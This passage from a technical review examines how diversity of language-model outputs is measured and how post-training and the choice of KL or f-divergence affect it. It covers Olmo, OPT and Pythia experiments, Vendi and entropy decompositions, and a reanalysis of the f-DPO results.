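Khoriaty and colleagues propose a score that needs neither an encoder nor a classifier. Its starting point is that if the answers in a set are alike, reading some of them makes the next one easier to predict. A base model, one that has had no fine-tuning, reads the prompt and the answers in sequence. Its surprise at the k-th answer is

a_k = −log₂ P(answer k | prompt and answers 1 to k−1),

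divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The researchers average over many random orders of the answers and keep the last value, a_n.

Random characters would get a high a_n, because they stay unpredictable however much the model reads. The score is therefore C · a_n, where the coherence term C is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise per byte when the model reads each answer on its own.

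They tested this on artificial sets of ten answers, with Qwen2.5-3B as the base model. Random characters scored 0.05, paraphrases of a single text 0.09, and coherent texts of several kinds, such as recipes, poems and code, 0.19. But texts of several kinds with their words scrambled scored 0.29, and a mixture of coherent and incoherent answers scored highest, at 0.41. A policy that sometimes writes nonsense could therefore score as more varied than one that never does.

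This score depends on the base model. With the older and smaller GPT-2, the coherent texts scored higher than the scrambled ones, at 0.26 against 0.19. The score also depends on the number of answers, n, because the model keeps learning from each additional one. Scores are comparable only if they use the same base model and the same n.

### Tests against temperature and human judgement

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2021) presented two ways to check a diversity score. In the first, a model generates sets of texts at different sampling temperatures, and a good score should rise with the temperature. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one of them and paraphrased it five times. A good score should be high for the continuations and low for the paraphrases. ConTest and McDiv are two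 collections of human-written sets labeled as having high or low diversity.

Khoriaty and colleagues ran both tests on their score and compared the results with those Tevet and Berant published. These are the Spearman correlations for prompt_gen, one of the three writing tasks.

| Score | Temperature | Human: ConTest | Human: McDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Sentence embeddings (SentBERT) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
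| Conditional surprise, a_n alone | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Conditional surprise, C · a_n | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The two tests rank the measures in opposite orders. Distinct-n correlates more strongly with temperature than embedding-based measures do, but much less strongly with human-made differences in content. Multiplying by C weakens the correlation with temperature and strengthens the other two. Raising the temperature readily changes wording, so a score can pass the temperature test even if it doesn't measure variety of ideas at all. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore treat that test as a sanity check.

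Embeddings do best on the human test. With the most favourable cut-off, SentBERT sorted between 76 and 90 per cent of the sets correctly, depending on the task and collection. However, the test is easy, because a score only has to separate five different ideas from five versions of one idea. Two policies trained with different divergences may differ far less than that. Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in how the workers produced the sets. The continuations the workers chose to paraphrase tended to have specific, dramatic endings, and a base model assigns these lower probability than ordinary ones. The result for C · a_n may also be somewhat inflated, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose that formula after seeing how several performed on the whole benchmark.

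Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) later evaluated diversity scores for commonsense generation, in which a model has to write plausible sentences under constraints. They used GPT-4o instead of crowdworkers to annotate the data. This is cheaper, but it raises the same doubt as the NoveltyBench classifier, because a score can match GPT-4o's annotations without matching a person's.

### Counting only acceptable answers

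An incoherent answer is usually far from every other answer in embedding space, so it raises the average distance. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose to give such answers no credit. They mostly used computer programs, for which they could test both quality and meaning without another model's opinion. They took 108 programming-contest problems and removed the question, which left only a description of the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same outputs on all of them. The score, which they call effective semantic diversity, is

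(number of different behaviours among the valid programs) / (total number of programs).

The score is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by the total number of programs, including invalid ones. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 16 valid programs with 14 different behaviours, and the second writes 30 valid programs with 18. The second model scores higher (18/32 = 0.56 against 14/32 = 0.44), even though a larger share of its valid programs are duplicates.

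Dividing by the number of valid programs instead would give 0.88 and 0.60, but this exaggerates the difference because larger samples contain a higher proportion of duplicates, as with distinct-n. If a model has five equally likely behaviours, a sample of five programs contains 3.4 of them on average, or 0.67 per program, and a sample of 32 contains nearly all five, or 0.16 per program. To compare only valid programs, Shypula and colleagues therefore used the share of pairs that behave differently, which in this example has an expected value of 0.8 at either sample size.

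The comparison covers models from the Llama and Tulu families that share a base model but differ in their later training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using either DPO or reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives effect sizes relative to SFT, in standard deviations. Positive values mean the preference-trained models scored higher.

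| Measure, for programs | RL | RL and DPO together |
|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 | −1.86 |
| Share of valid programs | +3.19 | +0.97 |
| Different valid behaviours per program written | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Pairs that behave differently, valid programs only | −3.12 | −1.31 |

Preference training reduces diversity as measured by embedding distance, but increases it when invalid programs count as zero. When the researchers discard invalid programs instead, preference training again reduces diversity, so the gain comes entirely from writing more programs that work. The gain also comes mainly from reinforcement learning. For DPO alone, the method that Wang and colleagues generalised to compare divergences, it was 0.39 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

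The right calculation depends on the purpose. Counting failures as zero suits someone who wants as many usable programs as possible from 32 attempts. To find out whether a divergence narrows the range of good answers, it makes sense to look at the good answers alone, because the theory of mode-seeking concerns how a policy spreads its probability rather than how often it succeeds. The standard for a good answer is also low in this experiment. The tasks don't specify an output, so a trivial program that counts its inputs would be valid.

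The evidence from creative writing is weaker. GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pair contributed

(quality of first) × (quality of second) × (1 − similarity).

Quality enters the score twice, so raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 for every story multiplies the score by 2.25 even if variety stays the same. Shypula and colleagues report a gain of 0.96 standard deviations for DPO over SFT, but their raw scores do not support this. Across the 12 matched pairs of Tulu models and prompt formats, DPO scored higher in six and lower in six, and the average difference was close to zero. With Tulu 3 70B and no examples in the prompt, DPO raised quality from 68 to 90 per cent but lowered the average dissimilarity from 57 to 25, and the combined score fell from 22.8 to 17.9. With two worked examples in the prompt, the combined score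 rose from 17.2 to 20.1.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates errors from variety differently, by calculating the average embedding distance for all answers and then for correct answers only. The paper calls the loss that remains among correct answers genuine narrowing. This made up 83 per cent of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions, between 57 and 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on the programming test MBPP and less than 10 per cent on another, HumanEval. On HumanEval, the base model's average distance was 0.411 for all its programs and 0.123 for the correct ones, compared with 0.093 and 0.091 for one of the fully trained models. However, the base model's figure for correct programs is uncertain because it solved few of the problems (the paper gives its accuracy as 1.6 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another).

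The paper also offers some evidence that variety among correct answers is useful. Two models each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice the embedding distance among its correct solutions. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

### Two studies of post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows Olmo 3, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, through two versions of the same training sequence (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning). The Think version learned to reason from the output of two teacher models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mixture. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. These are the results for WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas.

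| Model | EAD | NLI | Embedding distance | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 1.16 | 0.540 | 6.9 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.240 | 2.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.205 | 2.6 |
| Think, after RL | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.199 | 2.6 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.276 | 3.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.225 | 2.8 |
| Instruct, after RL | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.202 | 2.6 |

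The base model is the least varied by EAD but the most varied by embedding distance and Vendi. After DPO, Think has the highest EAD and NLI scores in the table but nearly the lowest embedding distance. In both versions, DPO increased diversity as measured by EAD and NLI but reduced it as measured by embeddings and Vendi.

The two scores also disagree on tasks other than stories. For the Think version, DPO lowered the embedding distance on all eight tasks other than reasoning and code, while the NLI score rose on seven of them and stayed the same on the eighth. The NLI changes were small, at most 0.05, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Even so, a researcher using only the embedding distance would reach a different conclusion about DPO from one using only the NLI score.

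The measures still disagree when only correct programs are compared. In the Instruct version, DPO reduced the distance between working MBPP programs from 0.179 to 0.118 when measured with a code encoder, but increased it from 0.683 to 0.777 when measured by comparing syntax trees, which represent the programs' structure. The pattern was the same on HumanEval.

The paper concludes that the models lose variety of meaning while keeping variety of wording. The embedding results support this more clearly than the NLI results do. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, the final Think and Instruct models had almost equal embedding distances, 0.091 and 0.090. But their NLI scores were 1.04 and 0.95, so Think's answers contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a range of opinions or simple inconsistency.

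Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed 62 per cent of the base model's embedding distance in the Think version and 38 per cent in the Instruct version. DPO then removed 4 and 23 per cent. SFT minimises the forward KL from the distribution of its example answers to the policy, so in this study the largest loss came from the supposedly mode-covering direction. The paper attributes this to narrow examples, which came from only two teachers, since a policy that covers every mode of a narrow target is still narrow. The two versions are not fully independent, because Instruct started from the Think model after SFT.

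Khoriaty and colleagues found much more agreement between measures. They sampled ten answers per prompt from the four stages of an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, at a temperature of 1.0. On 150 general instructions, the conditional-surprise score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. It also fell at each stage on 39 prompts from NoveltyBench. EAD and embeddings showed the same decline.

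EAD declined with training in OLMo-2 but more than tripled on Olmo 3's stories. Temperature explains little of this difference. When the researchers sampled the Olmo 3 base model at 1.0 instead of 0.6, with a tighter limit on improbable tokens, its EAD on stories rose only from 0.23 to 0.36. Length is a more likely cause. Khoriaty and colleagues stopped every answer at 100 tokens and then cut the answers to each prompt to the same number of bytes, whereas the Olmo 3 models could write up to 32,768 tokens. A base model that rambles or repeats itself would get a low EAD with the longer limit, but the 100-token limit would cut it short. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* argues that length does not explain its rankings, but it supports this by comparing average lengths between tasks, so the models may still have written different amounts on the same task.

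## Is variety counted within a prompt, across prompts or per token?

An experimenter can compute a diversity score on many answers to one prompt or on one answer to each of many prompts, and the same policy can look repetitive in one case and varied in the other. Entropy can also be computed per token rather than over whole answers. The theory about divergences concerns the answers to a single prompt, so testing it directly requires measuring variety within a prompt.

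### Definitions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define two levels for any diversity score D. They take N prompts and sample K answers to each, which gives the sets O₁, …, O_N. Then

per-prompt diversity = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ),

across-prompt diversity = D({y₁, y₂, …, y_N}),

where yᵢ is the first answer in Oᵢ. Per-prompt diversity is an average of N separate scores, and across-prompt diversity is a single score for one pooled set.

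The per-prompt and pooled sets usually differ in size. Kirk and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt and 500 prompts, so the pooled set had about 30 times as many texts. Self-BLEU and distinct-n change with the size of the set, and EAD only partly corrects for this. These scores are therefore suitable for comparing two policies at the same level, but not for comparing one policy's per-prompt score with its across-prompt score.

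Some published scores fit neither definition. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) samples 32 answers to each of 100 questions and cites Kirk and colleagues for its scores, but counts distinct n-grams within a single answer. That count measures how much an answer repeats itself, as PATTR does. The paper's self-BLEU and embedding scores compare different answers to the same question.

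The inputs can also vary when the prompt appears to be fixed. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) generated 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts and calculated a Vendi score per prompt. Base models often failed to write a story from the prompt alone, so each of the 50 samples also began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. A model with only one continuation for each opening would still produce 50 different stories, so the scores overstate how much a model varies when its input stays the same. This does not undermine the finding that instruction-tuned models scored lower than base models, because all the models received the same kind of openings.

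### Splitting entropy in two

An identity from information theory connects the two levels. If X is a randomly chosen prompt and Y is the model's answer, then

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers pooled across all prompts. H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the entropy of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing an answer reduces uncertainty about its prompt.

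Suppose there are four equally likely prompts and four possible answers. Model A has one fixed answer for each prompt, and a different answer for each prompt. Model B ignores the prompt and picks one of the four answers at random.

| Model | Across prompts, H(Y) | Per prompt, conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| B | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

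Across prompts, the models are equally varied. But if each is asked the same question a hundred times, Model A gives the same answer every time, while Model B gives each of its four answers about 25 times. When only one answer is sampled per prompt, as in Kirk and colleagues' definition, Model A can even look more varied, because its four answers are always different, while Model B's four include an average of 2.7 different answers.

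Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, apply the same identity to the Vendi score. Because that score is the exponential of an entropy, the sum becomes a product:

Vendi = Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi.

If Model A and Model B each answer all four prompts four times, and Model B uses every answer once per prompt, both have a Vendi score of 4. The score is the variety within prompts multiplied by the variety across prompts, which is 1 × 4 for Model A and 4 × 1 for Model B. The paper illustrates the difference with two sets of generated pictures of a dog and a bird. One set shows many breeds in response to similar prompts, and the other shows the same dog and bird in different scenes because the prompts asked for them. The ordinary Vendi score is higher for the set with different scenes, and the conditional score is higher for the set with different breeds.

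Conditional-Vendi can compare answers to similar prompts, so it does not require repeated answers to the same prompt. This saves computation, but the score then depends on how an encoder measures the similarity between prompts. If the prompts are all unrelated and each has only one answer, the score is 1 for any model.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) finds lower conditional entropy in models than in their training data, so the models give a narrower range of outputs for a given input than the data supports.

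High conditional entropy is not always a good sign, as Model B shows. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning to act over several turns, in tasks such as planning and web navigation. Some of these models wrote varied reasoning that had little to do with the task, which the researchers call template collapse. To detect it, they calculated the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in a batch and checked whether the true prompt gave it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a model whose reasoning ignores the prompt would pass this check 1.6 per cent of the time. One of their estimates of mutual information correlated with final task performance at 0.39, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14.

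Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse partly to the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which they say act the same way on every input. Their evidence is that the combined gradient of these two terms is about equally large for all prompts, but equally large gradients can point in different directions. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's answers to each prompt, which normally depend on the prompt, so the entropy bonus is a more plausible cause.

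### What the penalty acts on

With the prompt written out, the training objective is the average over prompts x of

expected reward − β · D(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)).

The divergence compares two distributions over answers to the same prompt, and training then averages the results across prompts. Calling a divergence mode-seeking is therefore a claim about diversity within a prompt.

The example with four prompts shows how badly an across-prompt score can test this claim. Suppose fine-tuning turns Model B, the reference model, into Model A. Model A has lost three of Model B's four modes on every prompt. The reverse KL is 2 bits, and the forward KL is infinite because Model A gives zero probability to answers that Model B gives. But the pooled answers have the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, so any divergence between the pooled distributions is zero.

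Within-prompt and across-prompt variety are not completely independent. For any f-divergence, the divergence between the pooled distributions cannot exceed the average divergence per prompt, so a policy that stays close to its reference on every prompt also stays close to it overall. But a policy can stay close overall while moving far from its reference on individual prompts, so an unchanged across-prompt score is no evidence that a fine-tuning divergence preserved the modes within each prompt.

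Across-prompt scores are useful for checking whether a chatbot gives every answer the same structure and cheerful tone. Its users may care about this more than about how much the answers vary when they repeat a question.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues provide the standard evidence that the level at which variety is counted matters. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on existing summaries and then by RLHF with PPO. The reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and RLHF penalised reverse KL from the SFT model with a β of 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1 and scored them with EAD, an NLI score and the average distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings.

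Measured by EAD and Sentence-BERT, per-prompt diversity was much lower after RLHF than after SFT, but across-prompt diversity was only slightly lower. NLI scores did not differ meaningfully at either level.

Kirk and colleagues show the LLaMA results only as charts, but they give exact figures for a parallel experiment with OPT, an older family of models. These are the results for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters.

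| Score | Per prompt, SFT | Per prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, the OPT model wrote almost the same summary 16 times for one prompt, yet none of the across-prompt scores changed. The per-prompt NLI score fell sharply at all five OPT model sizes, but not in LLaMA. The finding that RLHF leaves logical variety intact therefore depends on the base model.

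The embedding score splits in the same way as entropy. If the embeddings have length 1, the expected across-prompt distance equals the per-prompt distance plus the variance of the prompts' average embeddings. That variance plays the role of mutual information, because it is large when different posts lead to different summaries. In the table, it is 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28 after SFT and 0.73 − 0.06 = 0.67 after RLHF. After RLHF, the summaries of any one post were nearly identical, but they depended more on the post than they did after SFT.

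Kirk and colleagues describe the small drop in diversity across prompts as evidence of mode collapse across inputs, meaning that RLHF biases a model towards a certain style or content whatever the input. In the smallest OPT model, where the drop was largest, the across-prompt distance fell from 0.73 to 0.63 and the per-prompt distance from 0.50 to 0.15. Summaries of different posts became somewhat more alike, which fits the idea of a shared style. However, the difference between the two distances, which reflects variation due to the post, rose from 0.23 to 0.48, so the output still depended on the input.

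Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, without further training. For LLaMA, across-prompt diversity measured by EAD and Sentence-BERT was similar to or higher than with SFT. They conclude that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the drop after RLHF.

In initial experiments with models that follow general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the scores, designed for outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on longer answers, and that the RLHF models' tendency to write more distorted the comparison. This result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF preserved variety.

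Every RLHF policy in the study had a reverse-KL penalty, and strengthening the penalty did not restore the lost variety. The study tested no other divergence, so it cannot show whether reverse KL caused the loss. Its results still indicate that someone comparing divergences by their across-prompt scores could miss a nearly total collapse in variety.

### Tokens and whole answers

Many training programs report the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions because it takes very little compute. These token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole answer, but they do not show how much of the variety is in wording and how much is in content.

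Two hypothetical models write ten-token answers. The first chooses between two opposite recommendations at the first token, and the rest of its answer is then fixed. The second always makes the same recommendation but chooses between two synonyms at every position, which allows 1,024 different wordings.

| Model | Entropy of the answer | Average per token | Different recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
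| Chooses a recommendation | 1 bit | 0.1 bits | 2 |
| Chooses synonyms | 10 bits | 1 bit | 1 |

By token entropy, the model that chooses synonyms is ten times as varied. By meaning, it has no variety at all.

O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a series of models under controlled conditions and measured the diversity of both token-level predictions and generated outputs after each step. SFT and the reward-based step affected these two kinds of diversity differently, so a claim that a training step "reduces diversity" needs to specify which kind. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites O'Mahony and colleagues as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward-based step.

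An earlier dispute about OpenAI's models involved the same distinction. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the next-token predictions of a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model from the GPT-3 generation. Their ranking by entropy changed with the prompt, and the base model had the lowest entropy on one prompt. The post concluded that mode collapse in fine-tuned models was not a robust finding. A commenter objected that token entropy could stay similar while a model's many wordings "all end up in the same place", and suggested comparing the embeddings of whole samples instead. The objection is sound. A handful of prompts is also too few to characterize a model in general, and the entropy of one token is weak evidence about the rest of the answer.

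Averages over tokens have a further weakness, because most positions in a text offer little choice. A model may have several reasonable ways to begin a mathematical solution, but after "12 × 4 =" only one continuation is right. *SED-SFT* (2026) finds that the room for choice varies between tokens in mathematical tasks, and that encouraging diversity indiscriminately reduces accuracy. A per-token average combines the few positions where the model selects an approach with the many where variety would be a mistake, so it might barely change if one divergence preserved choice only at those few positions.

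Changing the sampler can raise token entropy without recovering lost answers. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* estimates the best pass@k a model could reach by sampling directly from its distribution over final answers. Temperature, nucleus sampling and similar token-level methods fell well short of that estimate.

### What an average over prompts can hide

Per-prompt diversity is the right level for the theory, but papers usually publish a mean over hundreds of prompts. Suppose one policy has an average embedding distance of 0.40 on each of 100 prompts, and another has 0.44 on 90 of them and 0.04 on the other ten. Both have a mean of 0.40, although the second policy gives nearly the same answer every time on a tenth of the prompts. Significance tests on the mean, such as the paired t-test that Peeperkorn and colleagues use, do not reveal this difference. Plotting the score for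 each prompt would reveal it, as would reporting the share of prompts below some threshold.

Pass@k is particularly sensitive to how results vary between prompts. If a model solves a question with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves each question half the time has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is also 50 per cent. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* analyses how pass@k depends on the distribution of pass@1 across questions, and reports that pass@k deteriorated rapidly during SFT while pass@1 improved, as the models converged on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question.

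Averages over tasks raise the same problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the Think version of Olmo 3 lost an average of 62 per cent of its diversity at SFT, but the loss was 64 per cent on GSM8K, 46 per cent on a harder set of geometry problems and 78 per cent on PRISM, whose questions concern contested values. Diversity fell on all three. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, finds that SFT on limited data can leave a model either less or more varied than the texts it learns to imitate, depending on the model and dataset. An average over such cases could be close to the target even if every case is far from it.

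Prompts can also affect one another during training. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. As training progressed, they counted the different final answers each model had produced for each question, and compared this count with that from an equal number of samples from the untrained model. Training reduced the number of different answers on average, even on questions that the model had not yet solved. By the end, the trained models had solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained models had with equally many samples.

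The loss of variety on unsolved questions is surprising because the reward produces no gradient on them. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, and when all the answers are wrong, their rewards are the same. If training on one question had no effect on others, the model would keep its original range of answers to every unsolved question. Song and colleagues infer that the model becomes more concentrated on questions it can solve and that this spreads to the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the trained and untrained models may leave different questions unsolved.

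The usual theory of divergences does not predict this effect, because its optimal policy is defined separately for each prompt. If every possible answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimum under any of the divergences is the reference model, with all its variety. Any loss of variety on such a prompt must come from the training process and the weights that all prompts share.

The direction of the KL penalty does not easily explain the narrowing either. Song and colleagues write their objective with reverse KL, but they point out that the gradient of their algorithm's KL term minimises forward KL. The narrowing therefore occurred with the supposedly mode-covering direction. This does not prove that forward KL fails to preserve variety, because the reward may have outweighed the penalty. However, a comparison of divergences should report solved and unsolved questions separately. A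 divergence could limit the narrowing on questions where the model earns a reward but fail to stop it from spreading to the others, and a single average would combine the two effects.

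## Does the best-known comparison show that reverse KL gives less varied text?

The f-DPO experiments are the usual evidence that reverse KL narrows a model's output. Wang and colleagues released them as a preprint in September 2023 and presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the loss of diversity under reverse KL as established and f-DPO as a way to overcome it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives much the same account. In the experiments, forward KL produced more varied text than reverse KL on every diversity score at every temperature. The results for the other divergences are less consistent, and the paper omits several details that would help explain the difference.

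### The f-DPO loss

DPO works backwards from a policy to the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Wang and colleagues extended this to other divergences. If u = π(y)/π_ref(y), then

r(y) = β · f′(u) + constant,

where f′ is the derivative of the function f that defines the divergence. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt.

For a training pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, gives the observed choice a probability of σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constants cancel, so the loss for each pair is

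−log σ(β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l)).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* omits β and the logarithm of σ from this formula, so its version does not reduce to ordinary DPO under reverse KL.

The derivation requires that f′ be invertible and undefined at zero. Both KL divergences, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences between the two KLs meet this condition, but total variation and chi-squared do not. The condition also ensures that the optimal policy gives every answer a non-zero probability if the reference model does. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences* (Wang, 2025), the first author's dissertation, attributes the greater diversity of forward KL to the fact that reverse KL lets a policy assign zero probability where forward KL does not. That contrast does not apply to the optimal policies in f-DPO, since neither assigns zero probability to any answer.

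A more relevant difference is how far each loss pushes the policy. The last column shows the factor by which the rejected answer's probability must fall for the policy to imply a 73 per cent chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. This assumes that β is 0.1 and that the preferred answer keeps its original probability.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Required fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 22,026-fold |
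| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1+u)) | 44,052-fold |
| α = 0.3 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 102-fold |
| α = 0.5 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 36-fold |
| α = 0.7 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 20-fold |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 11-fold |

Here α follows the f-DPO numbering, in which 0 is reverse KL and 1 is forward KL. At the same β, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, which have logarithmic derivatives, require enormous changes in probability. The other four losses require much smaller changes, even α = 0.3, which is numerically closer to reverse KL than to forward KL. The six losses therefore fall into two groups before any text is sampled.

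### The experiments

The first experiment used GPT-2-large to write film reviews and a sentiment classifier to reward positive ones, with β set to 0.1. Wang reports entropies of 3.66 for reverse KL, 3.75 for Jensen–Shannon, 4.03, 4.07 and 4.09 for the three alpha-divergences (in increasing order of α), and 4.12 for forward KL.

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic HH, a dataset of people's choices between two chatbot replies. They sampled 25 answers to each test prompt at temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 95 per cent. These are their results at a temperature of 1.0.

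| Score | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 67.19% | 66.80% | 59.77% | 61.72% | 57.42% | 54.30% |
| Entropy | 12.25 | 12.31 | 12.85 | 12.90 | 12.98 | 13.01 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.199 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.210 |

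Lower self-BLEU means more variety, so forward KL ranks first on all four diversity scores. Reverse KL ranks last on three of them and ties for last on distinct-1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence lets a developer trade accuracy against diversity.

Most of the change occurs between Jensen–Shannon and α = 0.3. At α = 0.3, the entropy is 79 per cent of the way from its reverse KL value to its forward KL value, and on the film reviews it was 80 per cent. This matches the grouping in the table of required falls.

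Wang and colleagues followed the original DPO code for training. In that code, accuracy is the share of test pairs for which training raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy is calculated on answers from the dataset, so it does not measure the quality of the 25 sampled answers.

All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so there were probably 256 test pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by one pair, and α = 0.5 beats α = 0.3 by five pairs. With 256 pairs, a policy that guessed would score between about 44 and 56 per cent in 95 tests out of 100, so the forward-KL result is indistinguishable from chance. The forward-KL policy may have learned little from the preferences, in which case it is unfair to compare it with a reverse-KL policy that learned much more.

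### The rankings at other temperatures

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison at the other two temperatures, without entropy.

| Divergence | Self-BLEU at 0.6 | Distinct-1 at 0.6 | Distinct-2 at 0.6 | Self-BLEU at 1.4 | Distinct-1 at 1.4 | Distinct-2 at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.8667 | 0.0092 | 0.0615 | 0.7975 | 0.0973 | 0.6574 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.8679 | 0.0099 | 0.0662 | 0.7995 | 0.1025 | 0.6439 |
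| α = 0.3 | 0.8611 | 0.0136 | 0.0899 | 0.7759 | 0.1107 | 0.6952 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.8579 | 0.0148 | 0.0950 | 0.7603 | 0.1101 | 0.6692 |
| α = 0.7 | 0.8563 | 0.0139 | 0.0905 | 0.7537 | 0.1151 | 0.6659 |
| Forward KL | 0.8515 | 0.0142 | 0.0926 | 0.7566 | 0.1233 | 0.7082 |

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as similar to the one at 1.0. The difference between the two groups is similar, but the order within each group changes. At 0.6, reverse KL is slightly more varied than Jensen–Shannon by self-BLEU but less varied by both distinct scores. At 1.4, Jensen–Shannon has the lowest distinct-2 of all six. Forward KL is not always the most varied, since α = 0.5 is more varied by both distinct scores at 0.6, and α = 0.7 is more varied by self-BLEU at 1.4.

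Counting entropy at 1.0, there are ten sets of scores in all.

| Claim | Scores in favour | Scores against |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL is more varied than reverse KL | 10 | 0 |
| Each alpha-divergence is more varied than reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon | 10 | 0 |
| Forward KL is more varied than α = 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Forward KL is more varied than α = 0.7 | 9 | 1 |
| Forward KL is more varied than α = 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
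| α = 0.5 is more varied than α = 0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon is more varied than reverse KL | 6 | 3, and one tie |
| α = 0.7 is more varied than α = 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

Forward KL and the alpha-divergences thus give consistently more varied text than reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL do not differ consistently, and neither do α = 0.5 and α = 0.7. Jensen–Shannon's text is never less varied than reverse KL's when measured by distinct-1, but it is less varied at two of the three temperatures when measured by self-BLEU.

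### The advice to use Jensen–Shannon

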